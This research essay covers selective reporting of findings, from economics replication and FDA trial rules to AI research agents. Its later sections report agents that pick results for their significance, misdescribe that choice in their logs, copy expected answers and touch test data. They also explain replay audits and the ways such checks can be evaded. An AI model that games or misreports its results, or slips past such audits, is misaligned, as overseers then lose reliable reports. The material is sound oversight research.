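A journal can remove much of the incentive to overturn results by accepting a replication before anyone knows the outcome. Reviewers judge the importance of the question and the quality of the plan, and the journal promises to publish whatever the replicators find if they follow the plan. Duvendack and colleagues counted 41 journals that offered this in some form by 2017, none of them in economics. Early review also lets the original authors object to a test like the one that removed Los Zetas before it produces an embarrassing result.

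Checkers should also be paid the same whether they confirm or contradict a result. With a fixed fee, a checker may do a superficial job. The receiver can reduce this risk by paying only for completed plans and by occasionally including a report with a known error.

Galiani and colleagues propose that journals check code themselves, after accepting a paper but before publishing it. People who need a dramatic result would then no longer choose which papers to check. Several institutions already follow some of these principles.

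| Source of checks | Who pays | Who chooses the target | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication Games | Volunteers, with their time | Teams of researchers | Authors can reply, then the report becomes public |
| Journal data editors | The journal | The journal's policy, usually covering all accepted papers with data | Authors correct the files before publication |
| NIH replication funding, as of October 2025 | The NIH, up to $50,000 | The original researchers | Mainly damage to the finding's reputation |
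| Second drug trial | The drug's developer | The regulator | The drug may not be approved |

### The Replication Games

The Replication Games are one-day events at which volunteers re-execute and re-analyse recent papers for the Institute for Replication. According to ZBW's *More than just copying*, a colleague told the institute's founder, Abel Brodeur, that he had no time for replications but would join a short workshop before a conference. Brodeur held the first event in Oslo in October 2022, on a free day between two seminars. He expected 10 to 15 people, but about 80 registered.

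Planet Money attended the 51st event, in Montreal, where 71 researchers formed 16 teams and each team had seven hours. Nobody was paid, but all participants became co-authors of a joint paper, whatever they found. Fourteen teams reported no major problem. The other two were the cartel team and a team that found a paper's shared files were missing data used in its analysis.

When a team finds a problem, Brodeur emails the authors in neutral language and invites a response before anything becomes public. This gives junior researchers some protection from retaliation. Not all participants came hoping to find mistakes. One laughed at the suggestion and said of the authors that "we've all been in their shoes". Teams get equal credit whatever they find, which makes it easier for such people to take part, although a sensational finding can still bring a team extra attention.

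The system is cheap to run because the volunteers' universities and families bear most of the burden. The teams partly choose which papers they check, so not every paper has a known chance of being checked.

### Journal data editors

A data editor re-runs the authors' code before publication, so an honest mistake in the files delays the paper instead of leading to a public correction. Because the check is routine, authors need not take it as an accusation. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Replication and transparency* argues for such editors and says that ideally they would also check how the authors built their dataset from the raw data.

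Re-running a paper's code cannot detect selective reporting, so a data editor deters it mainly by making later re-analysis easier. Kiri and colleagues share Lacetera and Zirulia's concern that checks by journals could discourage other researchers from checking. That risk seems small for selective reporting as long as readers understand that the journal only ran the code.

### Public replication funding

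The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer replication grants, ten years ago, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a much larger research budget but has struggled to choose which studies to replicate. In October 2025, IFP reported that the NIH's replication funding relied on the original researchers to propose their own studies. These researchers are unlikely to nominate their most doubtful result, and those who report selectively can choose not to apply. A separate NIH prize invited suggestions of influential research that needed replication, but it paid only for the suggestions.

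The NIH has since expanded its plans. In June, its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) asked the public how to identify work that needs replication and how to reward the people who do it. In October, the agency announced its first metascience office and a programme called R3PEATS, which will support research, partnerships, infrastructure and training (*NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery*, 2026). Reason's opinion piece *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026) objects that the NIH had asked its own grantees whether it should audit them. The criticism is fair with regard to deterrence, because infrastructure and training may make replications cheaper but won't deter researchers who don't expect a check.

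IFP estimates that a failed replication reduces citations of a finding by about 10% in the first year and about 35% after a few years. Retraction reduces them by about 60% almost immediately.

### A second trial for new drugs

Drug regulation came closest to making a repeat test compulsory. US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally took to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that by 2017 a single study had become the most common basis for approving a novel drug.

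In February 2026 two senior FDA officials made one pivotal trial the agency's default requirement for approving a drug (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They acknowledge that requiring a second trial cuts the chance that a drug with no effect appears to work from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that modern biology provides other evidence that a drug works, and that a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. The FDA may still require more trials if, for example, the drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a short-term outcome.

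In June, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) announced nonbinding revised draft guidance on how developers can rely on one trial. By the time comments closed in September, the policy had drawn criticism from several sources. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports former officials' concerns about how the FDA developed and announced it. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that the European Medicines Agency accepts a single trial only if it is exceptionally compelling, and that the agency's leaders oppose making one trial a rigid default.

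The second trial provides more protection when the drug was less likely to work. Suppose 10% of the drugs that reach this stage work, and a trial has 90% power. About 20% of the drugs that succeed in one trial would be useless, compared with fewer than 1% of those that succeed in two. If half of the drugs work, fewer than 3% of those that succeed in one trial would be useless. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the draft accepts this reasoning, and warns that the usual significance threshold may be too lenient for a single trial of an unlikely drug.

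The figure of 6 in 10,000 also assumes that the developer runs exactly two trials, but the developer pays for the trials and could run more. With five trials of a useless drug, the chance of at least one success is 12%, and the chance of at least two is 0.6%. A second success is therefore still valuable when some trials go unreported, but the regulator should ideally see them all. Under the draft guidance, the FDA should consider every relevant well-controlled trial, including those that found no effect.

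Developers can select confirmatory evidence too, because they may draw it from related diseases, similar drugs or patient registries and can search many of these for support. The draft recommends that developers discuss their proposed evidence with the FDA before the pivotal trial begins, which is the same safeguard as fixing a replication plan in advance.

### Has scrutiny changed what researchers report?

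There is little direct evidence that re-running results has changed how researchers behave. Several participants in the Replication Games told Planet Money that they would do their own research differently because someone might check it, but these are statements of intent from people who volunteered for a day of checking. Brodeur argues that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment, so even a small chance of a check could change behaviour across a field.

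The chance of a re-run is still very small. The Games had covered about 300 papers by February 2026, or roughly 90 a year, while the top 50 economics journals publish about 2,700 a year. Even if all the checked papers had come from those journals, only about 3% of the journals' papers would have been re-run. Under the deterrence condition, the penalty would then have to exceed 30 times the gain, even if every check were perfectly accurate. Authors who publish in the journals the Institute concentrates on are more likely to be checked, and may also overestimate that likelihood.

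Ankel-Peters and colleagues cite work by Askarov and others as evidence that stricter data-sharing policies encourage better conduct, but they doubt that transparency will be enough unless people use the shared data to challenge published results. A journal could test the effect of scrutiny directly by telling a random half of prospective authors, before they choose their analyses, that it will re-analyse their papers, and then comparing what the two groups report.

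## Replaying an AI agent to detect and correct selection

Selection is easier to measure in AI agents than in economists, because an experimenter can give agents data without any real effects.

### Evidence that agents select

In the test where all true effects were zero, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data on an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each recorded twice. The prompt said the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and asked the agent to discuss how exploratory that finding was. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result 98% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%, compared with the 5% expected from an analysis fixed in advance. Luna's rate was 97% on data from three published studies with a treatment that could not have had any effect. These rates are for agents asked for a compelling finding,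 and a neutral request might produce less selection.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two earlier systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that selected among experiments when deciding which to develop and report. Both can take a machine learning project from an idea to a finished paper. They score several candidate experiments and keep the best, and the scoring step has access to results on the test set, which researchers should use only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

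Agent Laboratory picked that candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% of the time afterwards. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82% to 31.5%. After the reversal, that system chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, which it had never done before. It also favoured easy benchmarks when it could see the best previous score on each one. Neither system seemed to choose evaluation metrics to make its results look better.

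Luo and colleagues had a language model audit projects for four kinds of fault, with half the projects in each set containing the fault. The model was right 51% of the time from the finished paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. For selection after seeing the results, it detected 32% of cases from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code. With the logs and code, it also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects.

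Newer agents also misreport their work on other research tasks. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) used AI auditors to read the logs of 300 research runs and found at least one integrity violation in 99.7% of them. Manipulated reporting and inflated claims of contribution made up 57.6% of the violations. The auditors looked for 14 kinds of violation, including fabricated citations, so the 99.7% is not a rate of selective reporting. In a separate test, about one in eight of the auditors' findings had no match in human experts' annotations.

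Selection can also begin before any analysis, when an agent decides which documents to read. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this selection using the logged probability that the agent would open each document.

### When the verdict changes but the estimates don't

An agent can also draw a selective conclusion from much the same estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They then repeated the experiment, telling the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs without this instruction and 18 of 20 with it. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Codex supported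 the hypothesis in 3 runs without the instruction and 5 with it.

Claude Code usually reached its new verdicts without stating a rule for what would count as support. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule written in advance, such as requiring a significant negative effect in four of six outcomes. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 2 of 20 did. Correcting the p-values doesn't solve this, because the agent can ignore them when it reaches its verdict. An overseer should write the rule and apply it to the full list of estimates.

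Merely telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support had little effect on their verdicts. Gunsilius and colleagues found something similar with newer models when they reran the persona experiment from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They reproduced its results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that suited its persona. Since a new model can behave differently, measuring how the agent in question selects is safer than relying on studies of older models.

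### How a replay works

We can't make a human analyst forget a project and start again on slightly different data to see whether they would choose the same analysis. An AI agent can do exactly this, because a fresh session has no memory of the last one. Its analysis is also a program, which anyone can run on other data without involving the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues use both facts in a procedure that starts after the agent has reported its result:

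1. Save the program for the chosen analysis, along with the original prompt and the agent's settings.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data, each a fraction of the original size.
3. Run the saved program on each subsample. Call the subsample favourable if the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported.
4. Reset the agent and give it the original prompt with one of the subsamples. Repeat this for many favourable and many unfavourable subsamples.
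5. Ask the agent each time to describe its analysis, and record whether it has the same statistical model and null hypothesis as the original.
6. Compare how often the agent chooses the original analysis on favourable subsamples with how often it would choose it overall.

If the agent chooses the analysis more often when its results look good, the original choice probably depended on the results too. This check doesn't require knowing how the agent searches or what else it tried.

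The subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets. Statisticians often resample data with replacement, but this creates duplicate rows that an agent might notice. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore sample without replacement. They also update the description of the data, because in early trials agents noticed that the stated sample size was wrong and spent part of their analysis trying to explain it.

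### The selection multiplier

Suppose the agent reports analysis *q* with a p-value of *u*. If someone had fixed *q* in advance and there were no effect, a p-value of *u* or lower would occur with probability *u*. But the reader sees *q* only because the agent chose it. The reader therefore needs the probability of such a p-value among the datasets on which the agent chooses *q*. Bayes' rule gives

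P(p ≤ u | agent chooses q) = P(p ≤ u) × P(agent chooses q | p ≤ u) / P(agent chooses q)

The first factor on the right is *u*. The remaining ratio is the selection multiplier, λ, which measures how much more likely the agent is to choose *q* when its p-value is that low. The corrected p-value is therefore

corrected p = u × λ

An agent that ignores the results has a λ of 1, and its p-value needs no correction.

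For example, if the reported p-value is 0.03 and λ is 2.42, the corrected p-value is about 0.073, which is no longer significant. To see why, imagine 10,000 datasets with no effect. Analysis *q* gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower on 300 of them. Suppose the agent chooses *q* on 1,000 of the 10,000 datasets (10%), including about 73 of those 300 (24.2%). About 73 of the 1,000 reports of *q* then have a p-value of 0.03 or lower, whereas a reader who took the p-value at face value would expect 30.

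The multiplier λ can be much larger. If an agent always reports the lowest of 20 independent p-values, then for a reported p-value of 0.03, λ is about 15 and the corrected p-value is 0.46.

The replays provide two rates. Let a₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses *q* again, and a₀ the share of unfavourable ones. If there were no effect, a fraction *u* of all datasets would be favourable, so

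λ = a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

Measuring the rates separately saves many runs. With a p-value of 0.01, only about one dataset in 100 would be favourable if there were no effect. The saved program can quickly sort thousands of subsamples into favourable and unfavourable ones, so the agent needs to analyse only a suitable number of each.

### Tests on simulated data

Gunsilius and colleagues first replaced the agent with a simple program so they knew the exact correction. The program tested six outcomes with no real effects and reported the lowest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Without correction, the p-values it reported would be significant 22% of the time. A correction based on 100 replays of each kind reduced this to 4.2% and led to the same decision as the exact correction in 98% of cases.

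The correction also worked with real agents. On the imaginary employment programme, it reduced Luna's rate of significant results from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays per dataset. On the three published studies, it reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9%. But the estimates were rough because Luna was so selective and its choices varied so much. It chose its original analysis again on 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones, and the median multiplier was 19. In 19 of 99 cases, it never chose the original analysis again, so the method could not produce an estimate and treated the result as not significant. This partly explains the low false positive rate.

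The correction can also miss real effects. The next table shows how often different tests were significant when the programme did raise employment. The agent's uncorrected p-value was significant every time.

| True rise in employment | Analysis fixed in advance | Agent's analysis on new data | Replay correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 68% | 50% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 98% | 88% |

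Replay is therefore most useful where nobody can collect an equally large new dataset, as with old surveys.

### Immigration and the minimum wage

In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna to write a brief for a group that favoured immigration, using surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries. Luna reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants, with a p-value of 0.0123. It had run the same regression on six outcomes and chosen this one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Yet in its log, Luna described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

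The replays contradicted that description. Luna chose the analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but only 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so λ was 2.42. The corrected p-value was 0.030, and it stayed below 0.05 after allowing for the limited number of replays. A selected result can therefore still be reasonable evidence of an association.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes comparing an agent's result with those of agents given the same data but other prompts. This check would not have flagged Luna's result, because about 12% of 811 analyses by agents with various prompts were at least as negative. All six of Luna's estimates were negative, so the clearest one didn't stand out. The check measures whether a result is unusual, but not whether the agent chose it for its p-value, as λ does.

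The other application used David Card and Alan Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. The team asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among defensible analyses. Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant. The team ran about 3,000 replays for each of four agents.

| Agent | Chosen again, favourable | Chosen again, unfavourable | λ | Reported p | Corrected p |
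|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.027 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Luna's corrected p-value is below 0.05, but the upper confidence bound on that value is 0.052, so the result isn't significant under the stricter test. In Luna's replays, the agents chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. AI reviewers nevertheless judged 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound.

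Sonnet did not select here. It usually declined to lead with the most compelling result, explaining in one run that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". λ was still only 1.01 when the team disguised the data, which suggests that Sonnet wasn't simply following Card and Krueger's famous paper, which it mentioned in 19% of its replays. Sonnet is not immune to selection, though, since it reported significant results on 74% of the datasets with no effects. In the minimum-wage prompt, the team openly asked for the most significant finding, which may have made the problem easier to recognise.

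### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents often try to correct for the number of tests they have run. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. The correction is valid only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might have reported. Agents instead count the tests they ran, and that number depends on earlier results.

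On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests and corrected for them, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Sol was replayed on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In at least a quarter of the replays it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, so its list was incomplete, yet correcting for that list was enough to make the result non-significant. The replays produced 129 different analyses in all, and correcting for just 38 would have raised the p-value to 1. The replay correction gave 0.053 because it depends on how strongly the results influenced Sol's choice of analysis rather than on how many analyses it tried.

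The agents' own corrections can also hide real effects. Sol reported the same analysis for all 49 simulated datasets with a moderate effect, but corrected for multiple tests in only 40. It judged 30 of the 49 effects significant. A correction based on how Sol selects when there is no effect would have left 39 significant.

A sound correction is of little use if readers don't see it. On the datasets with no effects, Luna corrected 58% of its significant results, and the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But no agent submitted the corrected p-value as its main result, and only 7–25% of the reports on significant findings included it in their opening lines.

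### Conditions and costs

The replay correction assumes that the agent selects on subsamples much as it does on the full dataset. This assumption can fail when the agent's choice depends on a rival result in the data. A rival result two standard errors from zero in the full data would typically be only about 0.6 standard errors from zero in a tenth of the data. An agent might abandon *q* for the rival in the full data but never detect the rival in a subsample. More replays would not help, because they would only measure the wrong multiplier more precisely.

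Larger subsamples reduce this problem, but they also resemble the original dataset more closely, including whatever features led the agent to choose *q*. The mathematical guarantee therefore requires subsamples that are a small share of the data. In both applications the subsamples were more than a third of the data, so those corrections are less secure than the ones in the simulations, which mostly used a tenth.

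Researchers must also choose the final prompt before anyone sees the data. If a researcher gets a dull result, rewrites the prompt and tries again, replaying the final prompt corrects only for the agent's choices. Replaying also doesn't correct for a researcher running ten agents and reporting the one with the best result.

Another problem for an overseer who distrusts the agent is that the method assumes the agent describes its own analysis accurately. Having a stronger model compare the analyses, as the researchers did for the minimum-wage data, makes the method less dependent on that description. The agent must also be unable to tell a replay from the original task, or it could behave better when replayed.

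The data must consist of many independent units, such as people or restaurants. The agent that reported the best of 20 useless training variants trained each one only once, so there are no repeated runs to subsample, and a fresh run is still the better check.

Where the method does apply, it takes a lot of computation. The two applications used 1,000 and about 3,000 replays for a single result. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between favourable and unfavourable subsamples cut the number needed by a factor of three to five. Whoever runs the replays should set the total in advance, because adding more until the corrected p-value falls below 0.05 is another form of selection.

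## Planning re-runs of an AI system's reported results

Replaying an agent thousands of times can correct one important result, but an overseer who receives a thousand reports needs a routine that takes less computation per report. The overseer needs to choose checks that the agent can't influence, find a suitable checker, set a re-run rate and decide in advance what to do if a re-run contradicts a report.

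### Keeping the check out of the agent's hands

Before the agent starts, the overseer should set aside test data on a machine the agent can't read from. Every score the agent sees gives it another chance to fit its choices to the test data, so each re-run should use data that hasn't been used for any earlier score. The overseer should draw the random seeds for a re-run only after the report arrives, because an agent that knew them could pick the variant that does best with them.

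*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure, the Discovery Certification Protocol, for results from AI research agents. Before the run, the people making the claim register the task, baseline, budget, and rules for stopping and for selecting a result. An independent authority holds the test data and fixes the records in advance, so that a missing run or a substituted model would show up later.

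Scoring should also happen outside the agent's control. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 small experiments, each with a success threshold registered in advance, and other agents carried them out. Kanke then deleted the results those agents submitted and re-ran their evaluation code on a new machine. This removes edited outputs but not bugs in the evaluation code, so three AI auditors, two of them models from the study, judged whether each experiment was valid.

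The surrounding software should log every run, since an agent that keeps its own log can leave runs out. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every action. Separate audit agents read this record and found that the research agent had accessed the test set while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and repeated the affected work.

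Finally, the overseer should choose which reports to re-run by lottery after they have all arrived, so that the agent can't predict the choice.

### What AI checkers can do

AI agents have become much better at re-execution. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on rating the reproducibility of 112 social science papers on a four-point scale. The best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time, worse than guessing, and an improved agent reached 36.6%. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) later used some agents to run the code and others to judge the results, and beat the best earlier system on this test by 21.9% in relative terms.

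*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex often failed because of missing packages and broken file paths, and it gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks. Apart from ten impossible tasks, the benchmark includes only results that came out the same when people ran the code three times, so the scores measure how well the agents reproduce results, not how much of the literature is reproducible.

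On CORE-Bench, a similar test that covers several fields, re-execution is close to solved. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that the best agent completed all 39 tasks in a corrected version and the next four completed 97.4%. In a small randomised experiment, people who worked with an agent reproduced a paper in less than half the time. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so an overseer shouldn't use it to decide which checks a person should review.

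Agents do less well when they have to write the code themselves. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, 2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. The best system matched the original sign on 91% of the coefficients it produced, and the worst on 75%. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time.

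The same agent also got different answers on different attempts. When two agents repeated 20 papers, the results differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25–32% of the comparisons between attempts. Many discrepancies arose because the paper had left out a detail, such as which number in the data stood for Democrats. A single re-implementation will therefore raise many false alarms.

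Machine learning papers are even harder to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested four agents on reproducing one central result from each of 100 papers. The highest success rate for any agent was 41% on papers with code, data and trained weights, 27% on those without weights and 15% on those without code. Stronger models were available and would probably do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, which suggests that the agents often gave up too early.

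An overseer should therefore record "no usable result" separately from "contradiction", and penalise only contradictions. Even completed checks can conflict with each other. In a public challenge, participants with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference. In their guide, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers told the agents to log their work claim by claim. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and 23% had at least one falsified or contested claim. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

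### Hiding the reported answer

The ten impossible tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench lacked necessary data or code, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code and Codex both recognised this every time when they had only the replication files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting the missing material.

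The 63.3% is 19 correct answers out of 30, from three attempts at each of ten tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But Kohler and colleagues saw the same behaviour in early versions of their system, when agents that could see the results often copied them. The wording of the prompt also matters. When Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the paper and asked for the defensible analyses that best matched it, accuracy on the impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex.

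Access to the paper raised Claude Code's overall accuracy only from 93.4% to 94.5%, which is too small a gain to justify the risk that the checker may copy the answer. The overseer should instead follow Kohler's design, in which one model extracts the method and blanks out every result, a second writes the code without access to the paper, and an ordinary program compares the numbers. Adding a few impossible tasks would show whether the checker reports failure.

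### When the checker resembles the sender

Two copies of a model may misread an instruction in the same way, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the result is correct. Suppose the model reporting the results makes mistakes in 100 of 1,000 reports. An unrelated checker that repeats 5% of these mistakes would miss 5 of them, while a similar model that repeats 60% would miss 60.

Those percentages are invented, because there is little direct evidence on how often models share errors. Kanke found that models can arrive at the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models, from two developers, all listed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams. This finding is about how models choose experiments rather than the errors they make, but it suggests that using another company's model may not make a check fully independent.

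Similarity between the checking model and the model that reported the results matters least for a replication with fresh seeds, because the checker only has to run fixed code and the random noise doesn't depend on which model starts the run. It matters most for re-analysis, where both models may favour the same method that makes the results look better. The overseer should then use a model from another developer and have people review some of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

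The overseer can also measure the checker's detection and false alarm probabilities directly by giving it some reports that show the best of 20 useless variants and others known to be honest.

### What an AI system gains and loses

If the sender is a person, the gain *g* from selective reporting might be a bonus, and the loss *L* when a re-run contradicts the report might be a damaged reputation. What *g* and *L* mean for an AI system depends on whether the system is still learning.

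During training, *g* is the extra reward that a selected report earns, and *L* is the reward the trainer subtracts after a contradiction. The penalty can work even if the system doesn't know about it, because reinforcement learning makes behaviour with a higher average reward more common. The deterrence condition therefore indicates whether training will encourage or discourage selection. But the system may get few examples to learn from. If it selects in 5% of 1,000 training reports, and the trainer re-runs a quarter of them with a detection probability of 0.9, the trainer will penalise only about 11 selected reports. The system might also learn to select in ways that the check misses, so the trainer should keep a different check for evaluation and never train on it.

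Once training is over, a penalty can't change the model's weights. Rejecting a report only cancels the gain, so *L* stays at zero. Having less autonomy, such as needing approval for every analysis, would be a loss only to a system with aims that autonomy serves. Closer supervision is still worthwhile because it protects the overseer even if it is no loss to the system. The people who deploy the system may also respond to penalties, for example if a re-run contradicts a report and delays their product.

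The evidence that AI systems respond to checks is thin. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to recreate figures from papers. An AI judge could inspect and re-run Faraday's code, and scientific integrity was one of the five reward criteria. After training, Faraday scored 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on new tasks. The researchers also observed that it avoided shortcuts that would make its results look better and was less likely than the frontier models to hard-code outputs.

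This suggests that training under such a judge can improve conduct. But the reward combined integrity with four other qualities, and the reported comparisons don't isolate the effect of re-execution. Falck and colleagues also didn't measure how often Faraday left out unfavourable results.

The evidence is weaker still for systems that only read about a check. The results with confirmatory prompts show that instructions can change an agent's conduct, but those prompts included no warning of a re-run or a penalty. An overseer could test the effect of such a warning by giving agents data with no real effects and telling a random half that their reported results may be re-run. If 54% of reports were significant without the warning and 27% with it, about 50 agents in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

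### One finding, many reports

Copies of a model share its dispositions, so evidence that one copy reports results selectively is also evidence about the others. An overseer can therefore learn about the model by pooling re-runs from many copies, whereas re-running one economist's paper reveals little about other economists. If the overseer finds that the model reports selectively on a certain type of task, they can review every report on such tasks, including those no one had planned to check.

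The overseer should pool results only across runs that use the same model version and similar prompts and tasks. Sonnet 5.5, for example, didn't report selectively in the minimum-wage replays, but it often reported significant results on data without effects. Pooling also means that a false alarm about one copy can affect every copy, so the overseer should wait until several re-runs contradict the reported results before restricting a whole model.

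### A schedule for 1,000 reports

Suppose a model submits 1,000 reports, each claiming that a change to a training procedure improves test scores. The model uses 50 GPU-hours per report. Forty of the reports would lead to high-stakes decisions, so the overseer replicates each of them with 12 fresh seeds.

A random draw determines which of the other 960 reports are re-run. This plan assumes that a replication with four fresh seeds contradicts 90% of selectively reported results and 10% of honest ones, and that the penalty is five times the gain from selective reporting. To deter selective reporting, the re-run rate must be at least 1/((0.9 − 0.1) × 5) = 0.25, which means 240 replications.

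A much smaller sample would be enough to show whether any selection is happening. If 5% of reports are selected, a random re-run has a 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% chance of exposing one. With 66 re-runs, the chance of exposing at least one is 1 − 0.955⁶⁶, or 95%. But 66 re-runs among 1,000 reports would deter selection only if the penalty were about 19 times the gain. They would also produce about nine contradictions, only three of them from selected reports.

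To protect honest work, the overseer can replicate each contradicted report a second time and impose the penalty only if that replication also contradicts it. If the errors in the two replications are independent, the detection probability falls to 0.81 and the false alarm probability to 0.01. Their difference is still 0.8, so the required rate stays at 0.25, but an honest sender's expected loss falls from 0.125*g* to 0.0125*g*. The benefit is smaller for an honest report of a small real gain, which could easily fail both replications.

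| Check | Reports | GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution: score the saved model again | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Replication before a costly decision | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Random replication | 240 | 10 | 2,400 |
| Second replication after a contradiction | About 34 | 10 | 340 |

The total is 4,040 GPU-hours, or about 8% of what the agent used. If 5% of the results in the lottery were selectively reported, about 12 results will fail both replications, and about ten of those will be selectively reported. If every report is honest, only two or three should fail twice. Twelve double failures would be strong evidence against the model, even though the overseer couldn't be sure about any single report.

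An agent that re-executes as well as Claude Code did would still get about one report in 15 wrong, so a mismatch should lead to a question or a second attempt, not a penalty.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and, for simplicity, lets a single contradiction trigger the penalty.

| Assumption changed | Random replications needed for deterrence | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance of exposing a case |
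|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 66 |
| Penalty is 20 times the gain | 60 | 66 |
| Penalty only equals the gain | Impossible | 66 |
| Detection probability is 0.5 | 480 | 119 |
| False alarm probability is 0.4 | 384 | 66 |
| Only 1% of reports are selected | 240 | 332 |

The penalty is the least certain of these values for an AI system. An overseer who doubts that the system responds to penalties should choose a sample size that is large enough to detect selective reporting, without relying on deterrence.

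### Experiments too expensive to repeat

Some training runs use so much computing that nobody will repeat them. Someone who wants to use the trained model can test it on new data, which takes little computing. Retraining is necessary only to check a claim that the method works in general.

A program chosen for its high score can do much better than new implementations of the same idea. In *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote several programs for each of four ideas for improving a classifier. The researchers picked the best idea and its best program, then compared that program with 12 new implementations of the same idea. On data not used for the selection, the chosen programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points in two workflows, while the new implementations beat it by 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks accounted for much of the gap, which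 was about 0.03 points in the median task.

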